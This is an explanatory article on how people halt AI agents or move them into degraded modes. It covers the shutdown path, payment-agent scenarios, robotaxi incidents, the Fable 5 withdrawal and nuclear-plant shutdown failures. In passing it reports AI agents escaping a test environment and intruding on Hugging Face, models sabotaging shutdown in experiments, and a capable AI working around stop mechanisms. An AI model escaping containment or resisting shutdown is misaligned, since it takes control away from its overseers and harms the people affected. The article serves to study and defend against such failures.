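# Human control over AI shutdown and degraded modes, and whether it stays reliable over time

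## What it takes to stop an AI system

Human control over AI shutdown is the ability of the people responsible for an AI system to halt it when they need to, or to switch it to a degraded mode, a deliberately reduced level of service. The subject draws on the engineering of emergency stops in chemical plants and on railways, and on newer research into how AI systems respond to interruption. It became a practical concern once companies began letting AI systems run code, change records and move money. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment, and about 700 of them broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, as Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026).

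An AI agent is a model joined to a program that lets it act. The model, usually a large language model, only produces text. The program passes that text to tools such as a file system, a browser or a bank connection, and feeds the results back so that the model can produce the next step. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that because the program is conventional software, people can halt an agent by conventional means whatever the model produces, provided that the agent cannot alter those means. For example, a model told to send an email only produces a request, and the program, which has access to the account, sends the email.

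A stop can therefore be requested or enforced. A requested stop works only if the AI system complies with an instruction to halt. It takes little effort and lets an agent finish a half-written record before it quits. But some models have sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in experiments, and an agent can also comply when it shouldn't. Perez cites one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. In an enforced stop, someone outside the system ends its processes, revokes its credentials, or cuts its computing capacity, network or power. In its interim guidance of August 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, likewise tells organisations not to "rely on prompting alone" but to combine prompts with technical and operational controls,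 as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

### The shutdown path

Even an enforced stop is only one part of the shutdown path, which has five steps: detecting a problem, deciding to stop the agent, issuing the command, executing it and verifying that the agent has halted. If any step fails, the agent keeps working, or nobody knows whether it has stopped.

Monitoring software, an employee or, as at Hugging Face, an outsider has to detect the problem. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to read an agent's transcripts, access logs and network traffic in near real time, and to protect those logs from alteration. OpenAI uses one AI system to monitor others, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An agent can act too quickly for a person to keep up. Perez describes one that sells off a portfolio faster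 than its owner can read the confirmations. Monitoring can also fail when a problem develops slowly, because an assistant may drift away from its task through a series of reasonable steps, none of which would justify a stop on its own.

Someone then has to decide whether to stop the system. The NCSC recommends that named individuals or groups be accountable for each agent's activity in higher-risk uses. According to an opinion article in Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts is that staff should pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Under such a rule, staff pause the agent when they are unsure instead of leaving it running. The company's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the human from this decision.

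A shutdown command has to get from the person who decides to a working control. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child without an account. The child can see the danger but cannot issue the command. A shutdown program, a network administrator, a cloud provider, or sometimes another company carries out the command, depending on which has the power to stop the system.

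Verification is the easiest step to skip, because a screen can look the same whether only the agent has stopped or the activity it started has stopped too. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, assigns this step to an independent verifier, separate from both the agent and the software that carries out the stop. The verifier looks for running processes and pending tasks and confirms that access permissions are gone. Neither the agent nor the shutdown software may edit its criteria or records. Lu, a researcher at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, points out that this check can be far easier than the agent's own task, because the verifier can see whether a process is still running without knowing how to solve the problem the agent was working on. In an emergency, the verifier should check after the stop to avoid delaying it.

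### Where an enforced stop can act

The most direct way to stop an agent is to end its process, the running copy of its program. This prevents new steps, but programs the agent launched may keep running, as may other agents to which it delegated work. An operator can also revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open accounts and services. The agent then loses access to those services but keeps running with whatever access remains. Cutting the agent off from model serving (the machines that run the model and return its output) leaves its program with nothing new to execute, but a script already under way does not need the model and continues. A network block confines the agent to its own machines, where it can still compute and change local files. It does not stop requests that outside services have already accepted.

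An AI system can also be stopped at a deeper level, through its hardware or power supply. A stop built into the processors, or a power cut, ends everything running on the machines it reaches. Work on other machines continues, and instructions saved on disk can restart the work when the stopped machines come back on. A large AI system has, in the words of Axios, "no single plug to pull". *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how engineers treat any single point of failure as a serious flaw and plan how to keep a service running if someone cuts the power to some of its machines. This redundancy protects customers from outages, but it also makes a misbehaving agent harder to stop by cutting power.

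The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner reports the agency's warning that this may take more than stopping the AI process, and that controls should also quickly restrict network access and interrupt the link between agents and the infrastructure that runs the model. This is easier if the parts are already separate. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency advises organisations to keep the agent's execution, its supporting infrastructure and the model service apart where possible. The agency also prefers short-lived credentials, which limit the damage if nobody revokes them in time.

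People also call several other measures shutdowns. A pause suspends activity but keeps the system's state, so the agent can resume where it left off, even in the middle of a mistake. A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one. The system keeps running, and any changes the newer version made to outside records remain. Withdrawing user access closes the service to customers, but the developer can still run the model. Anthropic, another AI developer, did this in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and access returned in stages by 1 July. Closing a developer's own service also does not stop copies of a model that others run independently.

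### A payment agent, stopped halfway

Suppose a company runs a payment agent that checks invoices against purchase orders and sends payment instructions to the bank. At 3 p.m. a clerk notices that the agent has accepted forged bank details for a supplier. By then the agent has sent a payment instruction that the bank will execute at 5 p.m. It has also started a records agent, which runs on a different server under its own account and looks for missing purchase orders. Finally, it has scheduled a new run in the company's job scheduler for 6 a.m. the next day to pay the remaining invoices. Both agents call the same model, which the company hosts itself.

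| What the company does | Queued payment | Records agent | Saved instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the payment agent to stop | Goes out at five | Keeps running | Start a new run at six |
| Ends the payment agent's process | Goes out at five | Keeps running | Start a new run at six |
| Revokes the payment agent's credentials | Goes out at five | Keeps running on its own account | Start a run that cannot pay, unless the scheduler supplies fresh credentials |
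| Cuts both agents off from the model | Goes out at five | Stalls at its next step; scripts it has launched continue | Start a run that stalls until the model returns |
| Blocks both agents' outside network access | Goes out at five | Continues local work | Start a run that cannot reach the bank while the block lasts |
| Shuts off the payment agent's server, by hardware or power | Goes out at five | Keeps running on the other server | Start a new run once a server is available |
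| Carries out a coordinated shutdown | Stops if the bank can still cancel it | Stops | No longer start anything |

Stopping any single component does not cancel the payment, because it is already in the bank's system. Only the bank can cancel it, and only until five. The opinion article in Gulf News makes the same point with a simpler payment workflow and adds that people may see a quiet dashboard and think the trouble is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. The NCSC's advice to give every agent its own identity helps a company trace which agent did what, but here it also means that a clerk who revokes the payment agent's key leaves the records agent's key active.

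Coordinated shutdown, the last row, is a design that Lu proposes for environments in which people test AI agents. It depends on a record that the agents cannot edit. While they run, the environment records all the work that each one starts, delegates or schedules, and the permissions involved. When someone orders a stop, a shutdown controller uses this record to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules, revoke access and disable any saved instruction that could restart the work.

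The order of these operations matters. Many services have a watchdog, a program that starts a replacement when it stops receiving a regular signal. If the payment agent has one, killing the agent brings up a new copy with the same forged bank details in memory, so the controller has to disable the watchdog first. Where a service must not be interrupted, Lu would have a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops.

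To verify the halt, the company would check both servers for processes belonging to either agent, look in the scheduler for the six o'clock run, test that the revoked credentials are refused, and ask the bank whether the payment is pending, cancelled or complete. It should get each answer from the system concerned, not from the agents' reports. Someone has to review the saved state before restarting, or the next run will begin from the forged details.

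Lu presents coordinated shutdown as a design pattern and reports no trial of it. Its weak point is its reliance on the record, because if the record misses a task, the controller must either leave that task running or stop unrelated work to be sure of catching it. Similarly, a successful verification covers only the conditions that someone thought to check. A shutdown also cannot recall anything that has left the company's control, so after five o'clock, recovering the money is up to the bank and perhaps the police.

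### From the escalator to the AI agent

Other industries have faced parts of this problem. Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop. An escalator has the simplest, because the hazard is visible, anyone may press the button, and pressing it is generally safe. In a process plant such as a refinery, an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release, so trained operators and automatic systems shut the plant down in a fixed order to a safe state, in which it does no further harm when left alone. On a railway, halting one train affects those around it. The passenger who pulls the alarm, the driver and the controller each know something the others do not, so they have to coordinate.

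Agentic AI combines these difficulties. Stopping the payment agent takes a sequence of steps because of the watchdog, and it takes coordination because the company can stop the agents but only the bank can stop the payment. In general, the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each halt part of such a system, but none of them can halt all of it. Perez adds that a capable AI system, unlike the other three systems, may model the stop mechanism and work around it. He ranks the escalator as the easiest to stop and the AI agent as the hardest, but he doesn't rank the plant against the railway because they are hard to stop for different reasons.

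He also tried to measure how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models from different laboratories coded some 1,400 reported incidents and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he retained. Where someone could have stopped an agentic or physical system but did not, what was missing was mostly the technical capacity to do so; for informational and economic harms, it was mostly legal authority. The database covers only harms, so it leaves out cases in which somebody intervened before any harm occurred. The 80 per cent figure therefore does not measure how often a stop works when people try it.

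A working emergency button does not guarantee that someone will stop an escalator promptly. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, though two incidents are too few to show whether the campaign helped.

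The payment company's coordinated shutdown could pass a full test on installation day and still fail to stop the agent two years later. A software update may have moved the scheduler to a server that the controller cannot reach, and nobody will notice until the controller is used. The clerk who knew whom to call at the bank may have left, or may not have practised since the test. The company may have replaced the model several times, and the current one may respond to an interruption differently from the original. Whether the shutdown stays reliable depends on the mechanism, the people and the AI system, and a test on installation day cannot show that any of them will remain reliable.

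## Safe states and degraded modes

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to bring a high-risk AI system to a halt "in a safe state". Perez complains that rules of this kind rarely settle what a safe state is. Engineers consider a state safe if the system does no further harm when left alone. This rules out any state that someone has to maintain. A car held on a hill by the driver's foot on the brake is stationary, but it reaches a safe state only when the driver sets the parking brake. The test also covers harm to the surroundings, so the same car is safe in a depot but dangerous across a tram line. Ending the payment agent's process does not produce a safe state either, because the queued payment still goes out.

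Engineers also classify systems by how they respond to a failure. A fail-safe system halts. On a train, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so they engage if a hose bursts. A fail-operational system keeps working, as an airliner does after losing one of several flight computers. Airliners carry the extra computers because an aircraft in the air has no safe state to halt in. Fail-safe design therefore assumes that a halted system is harmless in its surroundings.

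Graceful degradation is an orderly move into a degraded mode. Suppose the payment agent loses its connection to the bank. If its designers planned for the loss, it might enter a degraded mode in which it keeps checking invoices but holds the payments for a clerk. The move is graceful if no payment gets lost or goes out twice. If the agent instead retries until it crashes, it has simply failed. A fail-operational system may enter a degraded mode or keep up full service, since the term means only that service continues. A degraded mode is usually not a safe state, because the system is still acting and people still have to watch it.

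### A ladder from full service to a stop

An operator can set up a series of degraded modes that ends in a complete stop. The table lists the steps for an AI service, roughly in order of how much service each one takes away.

| Rung | What changes | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | The system does less work per hour | A rate limit outside the agent's control, and a rule for requests that have to wait |
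| Remove tools | The agent loses, say, its access to the bank | Separate permissions for each tool, and no remaining tool that can do the same job |
| Restrict a capability | The system declines certain subjects or certain users | A way to recognise those requests or users as they arrive |
| Fall back to a weaker or earlier model | Another model does the work | A model that is still running, has spare capacity and accepts the same requests |
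| Hand over to people | Staff do the work or approve each step | Enough staff, with the information, authority and practice to do it |
| Stop | Nothing runs | A complete shutdown path, and a safe state at the end of it |

Which degraded mode helps depends on the hazard. Throttling helps when harm grows with the number of actions. For example, a clerk cannot check 600 payments an hour from an agent but might keep up with ten. Throttling does little to prevent a single large payment to a forged account. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill, would have developers throttle, suspend or shut down dangerous systems, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

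Removing a tool prevents an action only if the agent has no other way to do it. For example, an agent that can run arbitrary commands and read a stored bank key can still make payments without the payment tool.

Switching models helps if the model is the problem, but a weaker model that inherits the payment agent's saved notes, including the forged bank details, will pay the same wrong account. The fallback model also has to be available. Claude Marketplaces, a newsletter about Anthropic's products, warned readers that calls to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 would return errors from 15 June 2026, when Anthropic retired both. A company whose emergency plan named one of them had to notice the retirement and update the plan to keep a working fallback.

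Whether people can take over an AI's work depends on how long they must do it. An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' commentary, describes a hypothetical accountancy practice whose agent enters new clients into the billing system, runs compliance checks and sends out engagement terms. The practice could manage without the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous. The article recommends making and testing plans to switch to another provider, conventional software or manual work. Manual work also requires staff who still know how to do it, and they can lose that skill over time.

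If a provider stops a model, a customer's system that depends on it fails unless the customer has built its own degraded modes that work without that model. The Mondaq article points out that hosting the model in the customer's own country does not prevent a shutdown, because the provider can still connect to the data centre and stop the service. Anthropic's standard terms also let it suspend a service that the law prohibits, without liability for the customer's losses.

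### Cruise: a pullover that dragged a pedestrian

A robotaxi can endanger someone while moving to what seems its obvious safe state, stationary and out of traffic. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The Cruise car could not stop in time and hit the pedestrian. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* recounts that the car then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian, and came to rest on top of them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimated that the car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

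Pulling over was a safety measure, and it is often right, because a car stopped in a traffic lane after a crash can cause another. In this crash, Cruise's software misclassified the impact as a lateral collision and commanded a pullover, according to the company's explanation in Audacy's *GM's self-driving car recalled after dragging pedestrian*. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, Cruise said that after some collisions, the collision detection system could make the car try to pull over when it should have remained stationary. The recall covered 950 vehicles. Cruise said that with its updated software, the car would have stayed where it was.

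The car therefore had two candidate safe states, staying put or pulling over to the roadside, and the software had to choose between them based on a diagnosis made immediately after an impact. Pulling over was itself hazardous, because the harm came from the movement rather than from where the car meant to park. A rule to always stay put would have prevented the dragging but left other cars stopped in live lanes.

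Such a fault can go unnoticed for a long time. In the chronology that NHTSA published, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would take between three and a half months and almost three years to cover that distance. Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, the day it reached the estimate. NHTSA at first had incomplete information about the fault because two of Cruise's crash reports left out what happened after the impact. It later imposed a consent order on the company over its incomplete reporting.

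### Waymo: a fleet that waited for answers

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights on major roads. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis there, describes what happened in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask for confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog that delayed some responses and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

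Each car's request was reasonable on its own, but the same event prompted many cars to send requests at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the people on duty can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day five arrive each minute, and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises arrivals to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes. Adding staff helps only if they can start before the queue has formed.

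A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, so freeing one might require moving another first. That is difficult if the company's remote assistance treats each car as independent. A state that is safe for one car may therefore be unsafe for a fleet.

Waymo adopted the confirmation procedure out of caution during its early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. The company says it is now refining the procedure to match the current scale, and giving cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions with failed signals more decisively. This shortens the queue by removing some of the human checks. On the day of the outage, Waymo eventually moved to more restricted modes, pausing the service, directing the cars to pull over and park, and returning them to depots in waves.

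Waymo does not report how many cars stalled or for how long, so its account is better evidence of why they stalled than of how much disruption they caused. Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks regulators should require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could cut off the cars from the people who answer their confirmation requests, as well as cut power to the traffic lights. A company whose AI agents all ask for approval when something unusual happens faces the same risk, because a single outage would lead them all to ask at once.

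### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Cruise and Waymo each had a degraded mode that worked badly, but when Anthropic needed one in June 2026, it had not built one. On Tuesday 9 June it had released two versions of the same underlying model: Claude Fable 5, which was for the public and had safeguards around dangerous subjects, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On Thursday evening Amazon told administration officials that it had found a way past the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

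Accounts of the next day differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without further details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

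The directive was an export control letter from the Commerce Department. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, wherever that person was, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this a novel use of the department's powers, because the department had consistently held that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

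The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the directive also covered foreigners inside the United States. A nationality check has to be in place before such an order arrives, with users' documents already on file. Anthropic had no degraded mode that restricted access by user, so it used the next option it had, a full withdrawal. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

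This stopped two models completely, but Anthropic's service continued because its other models stayed available. Claude Marketplaces reported that new sessions went to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, while software that called Fable 5 directly received an error. One decision by the provider therefore put some users into a degraded mode and left others to handle a failure themselves.

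Access returned in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could manage this rule because it knew which organisations it dealt with and no longer had to establish each person's nationality. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the model was withdrawn, and promised to restore it on other companies' cloud services as quickly as possible.

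By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Such a narrow restriction might have made the full withdrawal unnecessary. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic disputes that there was a serious problem to fix, and reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. But the narrow restriction did not exist on 12 June, and under the terms of the directive it would not have been enough that evening. *The Once and Future Fable*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who haven't prepared a good way to take a model down may do it anyway, haphazardly and destructively.

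### A fallback in daily use

Anthropic did have one working degraded mode for the same model. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, recorded it on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in its main test index, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic found that the fallback reduces cybersecurity capability as intended, with Fable 5 performing about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests when the classifiers are active.

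Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how the diversion works for developers who build on the models. If a classifier declines a request, Anthropic's servers can run the same request on another model and return a single response, which names the model that answered and marks where the handoff occurred. If the first model has already streamed part of its answer, the second continues from that text but does not receive the first model's unfinished tool requests. Later requests in that conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Ordinary traffic uses every part of this process, so a defect in the handoff will probably show up in routine use.

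The fallback covers only some failures. At launch, developers who had not enabled it got a refusal and no answer. Only a classifier's decision triggers it, so customers still get an error when there is an overload or a server error. It would probably not have helped a developer whose calls to Fable 5 began failing on 12 June. The fallback model can also run short of capacity, in which case the customer gets the original refusal. The fallback handles a twentieth of sessions each day, which does not show that it could handle all of them. Anthropic advises developers to arrange enough capacity for the volume they expect.

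Users also need to know when a model is in a degraded mode. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 gave degraded responses to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. A person who isn't told that an answer was deliberately weakened may take it for the model's best work, and a company testing the model may misjudge what it can do.

### The argument against emergency-only fallbacks

Some software engineers, including Jacob Gabrielson of Amazon, would require daily use of every fallback. In *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an article in Amazon's Builders' Library, he argues that code which runs only in emergencies is hard to test, can contain unnoticed faults for months or years, and often makes an outage worse. His main example is Amazon's website, whose servers read delivery times from a cache, a fast store of ready answers, and queried the main database directly if the cache failed.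 When the caches all failed at about the same time, every server queried the database and overwhelmed it. The website went down, and the warehouses that relied on the same database stopped too. Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages with no delivery times.

Gabrielson adds that the design made little sense even in principle. If querying the database directly had been reliable enough for an emergency, the website could have done it all the time, without the cache. He recommends making the main path more reliable, or running both paths continuously so that neither is reserved for emergencies.

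His argument is strongest against fallbacks that try to deliver the same service by another route. A page without delivery times is also a degraded mode, and a better one than the fallback Amazon built, because it doesn't query the database. By the same reasoning, withholding payments is a better fallback for an AI service than having a second agent make them through a different connection. Both need testing, but withholding payments involves fewer parts that can fail.

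George Candea and Armando Fox, then computer scientists at Stanford University, took the idea further in *Crash-Only Software* (2003). Most programs can end by an orderly shutdown or by a crash. Since nobody can rule out crashes, a program has to survive them anyway, so Candea and Fox conclude that the orderly shutdown is redundant. In their design, a program stops only by being crashed and starts only by running its recovery procedure. Recovery code, normally the part that runs least, therefore runs at every start. The switch that crashes the program is an enforced stop because it sits outside the program and uses none of its code.

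This works only if the program can be killed safely at any moment. It has to keep everything important in a separate data store. The programs that depend on it need time limits so that they don't wait forever for a reply, and they must be able to repeat a request safely. The payment company could apply the design by recording each step in a database, killing the agent every evening and restarting it from the records every morning. A clerk who killed it at 3 p.m. would then be using the same procedure the scheduler uses every evening. The bank would need to recognise a repeated instruction, so that an agent killed between sending a payment and recording it does not pay the supplier twice.

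Candea and Fox designed crash-only software to recover quickly, but an agent with forged bank details in its records should stay down until someone has corrected them. The company's emergency stop therefore also needs a hold that prevents the restart. A hold kept for emergencies would rarely be used, which is the weakness that crash-only design was meant to remove. The company could instead apply the hold every night and have a person release it each morning.

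The main objection is that some stops are too disruptive to use every day. Even a safe refinery shutdown loses production. Few companies would cut the power to a data centre every evening, or withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people to check that they can. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a model's sudden disappearance could disrupt the workflows built on it.

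Daily use on a small scale answers part of this objection. An operator can kill one agent out of a hundred, or issue credentials that expire every hour so that agents lose access and have to ask for it again. But Waymo's cars already sent confirmation requests in ordinary driving and in smaller outages, and the process still failed when much of the fleet needed it at once. Regular use shows only that a mechanism works at its usual volume. If a stop has to reach every machine, or is too disruptive to carry out in full, the operator must leave at least part of the mechanism idle between periodic tests, when it can break without anyone noticing.

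## How an unused shutdown mechanism stops working

Engineers call a fault latent when it sits in a standby mechanism and stays hidden until someone tests the mechanism or needs it. A smoke alarm with a flat battery has a latent fault. So does a shutdown controller after an update has moved the job scheduler out of its reach. The case for expecting such faults to build up has three premises:

1. The mechanism is idle most of the time.
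2. Faults can arise while it is idle.
3. Nobody notices them while it is idle.

If all three are true, a mechanism that nobody tests becomes more likely to fail on demand over time. For example, suppose a stop has a 2 per cent chance each month of developing a fault that disables it. After two years without a test, the chance that it no longer works is about 38 per cent. This reasoning applies only to faults that develop after installation. If someone wired the stop wrongly when installing it, it is unreliable from the start but doesn't get worse, and one good test would find the mistake.

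A shutdown script can stop working while unused because it depends on things outside itself, such as server addresses, account names and permissions. When someone changes one of these, the script can fail although nobody has edited it. It can also fail just because time has passed, since many digital keys and certificates expire. The script itself doesn't wear out as an idle machine does, so its reliability depends mostly on how much has changed since the last test, and less on how long ago the test was. A stop that might work for years in a system left alone might break within a month at a company that reorganises its agents every week.

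The first premise applies mainly to the parts of a software stop that are too disruptive for daily use, such as a block on a whole region's network traffic. The third premise does not always hold, because designers can make a mechanism reveal its own faults. For example, a burst hose in a train's air brakes stops the train, so people notice. In software, a controller could send out a regular signal, and the program around each agent could halt the agent when the signal ceased. If the controller crashed, every agent would halt and someone would investigate. This design would cause some unnecessary stops. It would also reveal only a lost signal, so if someone forgot to connect an agent to the controller, that agent would keep running unnoticed.

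### Salem Unit 1: two breakers that stuck

The reactors at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey also shut down on the loss of a signal. On 22 and 25 February 1983, the automatic shutdown of Unit 1 failed, and operators shut the reactor down by hand both times. It was running at low power, and nothing was damaged. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* reports that no American commercial reactor had previously failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal.

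Electric power holds the control rods of such a reactor out of the core. At Salem the current passed through two circuit breakers in series, so if either opened, the rods lost power and dropped into the core. Each breaker had two devices that could open it. In one, the undervoltage attachment, a coil held a latch in place as long as the coil had voltage. When the protection system cut the voltage, the latch was supposed to release a lever that opened the breaker. The other device, the shunt trip, opened the breaker when it received current. An automatic signal operated only the undervoltage attachment, but the manual switch operated both.

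On 22 February the plant was starting up and had reached 20 per cent power when it lost an electrical supply that fed the water controls. Water in the steam generators fell until the protection system signalled a shutdown, but neither breaker opened. The operators had been watching the plant for about 20 seconds and had already decided to act. One of them accidentally pulled the handle off the manual switch and had to put it back on, but the manual shutdown still came only about three seconds after the automatic signal, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*.

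Because the gap was so short, the plant's owner did not realise that the automatic shutdown had failed, and its investigation concentrated on why the operators had stepped in. The operators had also cleared the alarm panel without noting which alarm came first. A computer printout recorded the whole sequence, but the plant had no formal procedure for reviewing a shutdown. Nobody read the printout closely until the NRC started asking questions on 26 February. By then the owner had restarted the reactor, and the breakers had failed again on 25 February, with the reactor at 12 per cent power. This time 25 seconds passed between the automatic signal and the manual shutdown, and the operators took about half an hour to recognise that the protection system had failed. Latent faults usually go unnoticed because the equipment is idle, but this one went unnoticed on 22 February because the operators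 shut the reactor down successfully by hand.

The NRC's *Salem Restart Evaluation* (1983) attributes the failure to worn latches in the undervoltage attachments, with the wear accelerated by poor maintenance and a lack of lubrication. The plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them and had no written procedure for it. A breaker on Unit 2, the neighbouring reactor, had already failed a test in August 1982, and another failure followed during a real shutdown on 6 January 1983. Staff then cleaned and lubricated the attachments on Unit 1 while a representative of Westinghouse, the manufacturer, watched, but they did not follow Westinghouse's latest recommendations. The breakers were missing from the station's equipment list. The work order wrongly classed the job as unrelated to safety, so the quality department did not review it.

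Salem only partly fits the argument from idleness, because the breakers were not idle. Staff tested the automatic release of each breaker every two months and exercised the breakers weekly through the shunt trip. The weekly exercise did not test whether the undervoltage attachment could open the breakers. It may also have added to the wear, since the NRC listed operating the breakers more often than the designers intended among the likely contributors. The NRC later rejected a plan to keep exercising the shunt trip every week. Both breakers had opened correctly on 20 February, two days before the first failure. A sticking latch may release on one day and jam on another, so one successful opening is weak evidence that it works.

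The second breaker was there in case the first one failed, but both had the same kind of attachment and the same history of neglect, so the same fault could disable both. In the model used in the NRC's later analysis, one breaker fails about 1.5 times in 1,000 demands. If the two failed independently, both would fail about twice in a million demands. The model assumes instead that when one breaker has failed, the other fails 19 per cent of the time, so both fail almost three times in 10,000 demands, more than a hundred times as often.

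The manual shutdown worked because it sent current to the shunt trip, which did not rely on the sticking latch. But a manual shutdown depended on someone in the control room acting in time. In its model, the NRC assumed a one in ten chance that nobody would, and it estimated the chance of core damage across the two events at about 1 in 200.

The NRC fined the owner $850,000, its largest fine up to that time, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. Before Unit 1 could restart, the plant had to install new undervoltage attachments. The manufacturer operated each one 25 times, and the plant operated it at least another ten times. From then on, staff had to test the attachment, the shunt trip and the manual switches separately before each startup. Every six months they also had to measure the force of the attachment's lever, which can catch a weakening part before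 it fails. If the force was less than twice what was needed to open the breaker, they had to treat the breaker as out of order, even if it still opened.

The NRC also studied what Salem meant for other plants, in a report known as NUREG-1000. In July 1983 it sent every operating reactor a letter, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983). Before restarting after any unscheduled shutdown, plants had to understand the cause and check that the safety equipment had responded as it should. They had to list their safety equipment correctly, keep the manufacturers' information up to date, and test the equipment after maintenance. They also had to make the shutdown system more reliable, partly by having the automatic signal operate the shunt trip as well. Most of this required new procedures and training rather than new equipment.

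NUREG-1000 also recommended giving Westinghouse reactors an additional shutdown system of a different kind. At a meeting on the report, whose record the NRC published, W. Kerr asked how this fit a failure caused by poor maintenance and management. A different mechanism is less likely to fail at the same time for the same technical reason, as the shunt trip showed, but a plant that neglects one mechanism may neglect the other too. Likewise, two copies of an AI shutdown controller will both miss a server if they use the same outdated list. A network block is a better backup if someone maintains it.

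### Deepwater Horizon: faults that passed the tests

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, in the Gulf of Mexico, had an automatic emergency system with several latent faults. On 20 April 2010, gas and oil escaped from the Macondo well and exploded on the rig, killing 11 people. On the seabed, a stack of valves called a blowout preventer could close off the well. If the stack lost power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig, the emergency system was supposed to drive two blades through the drill pipe and seal the well. Either of two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could do this alone.

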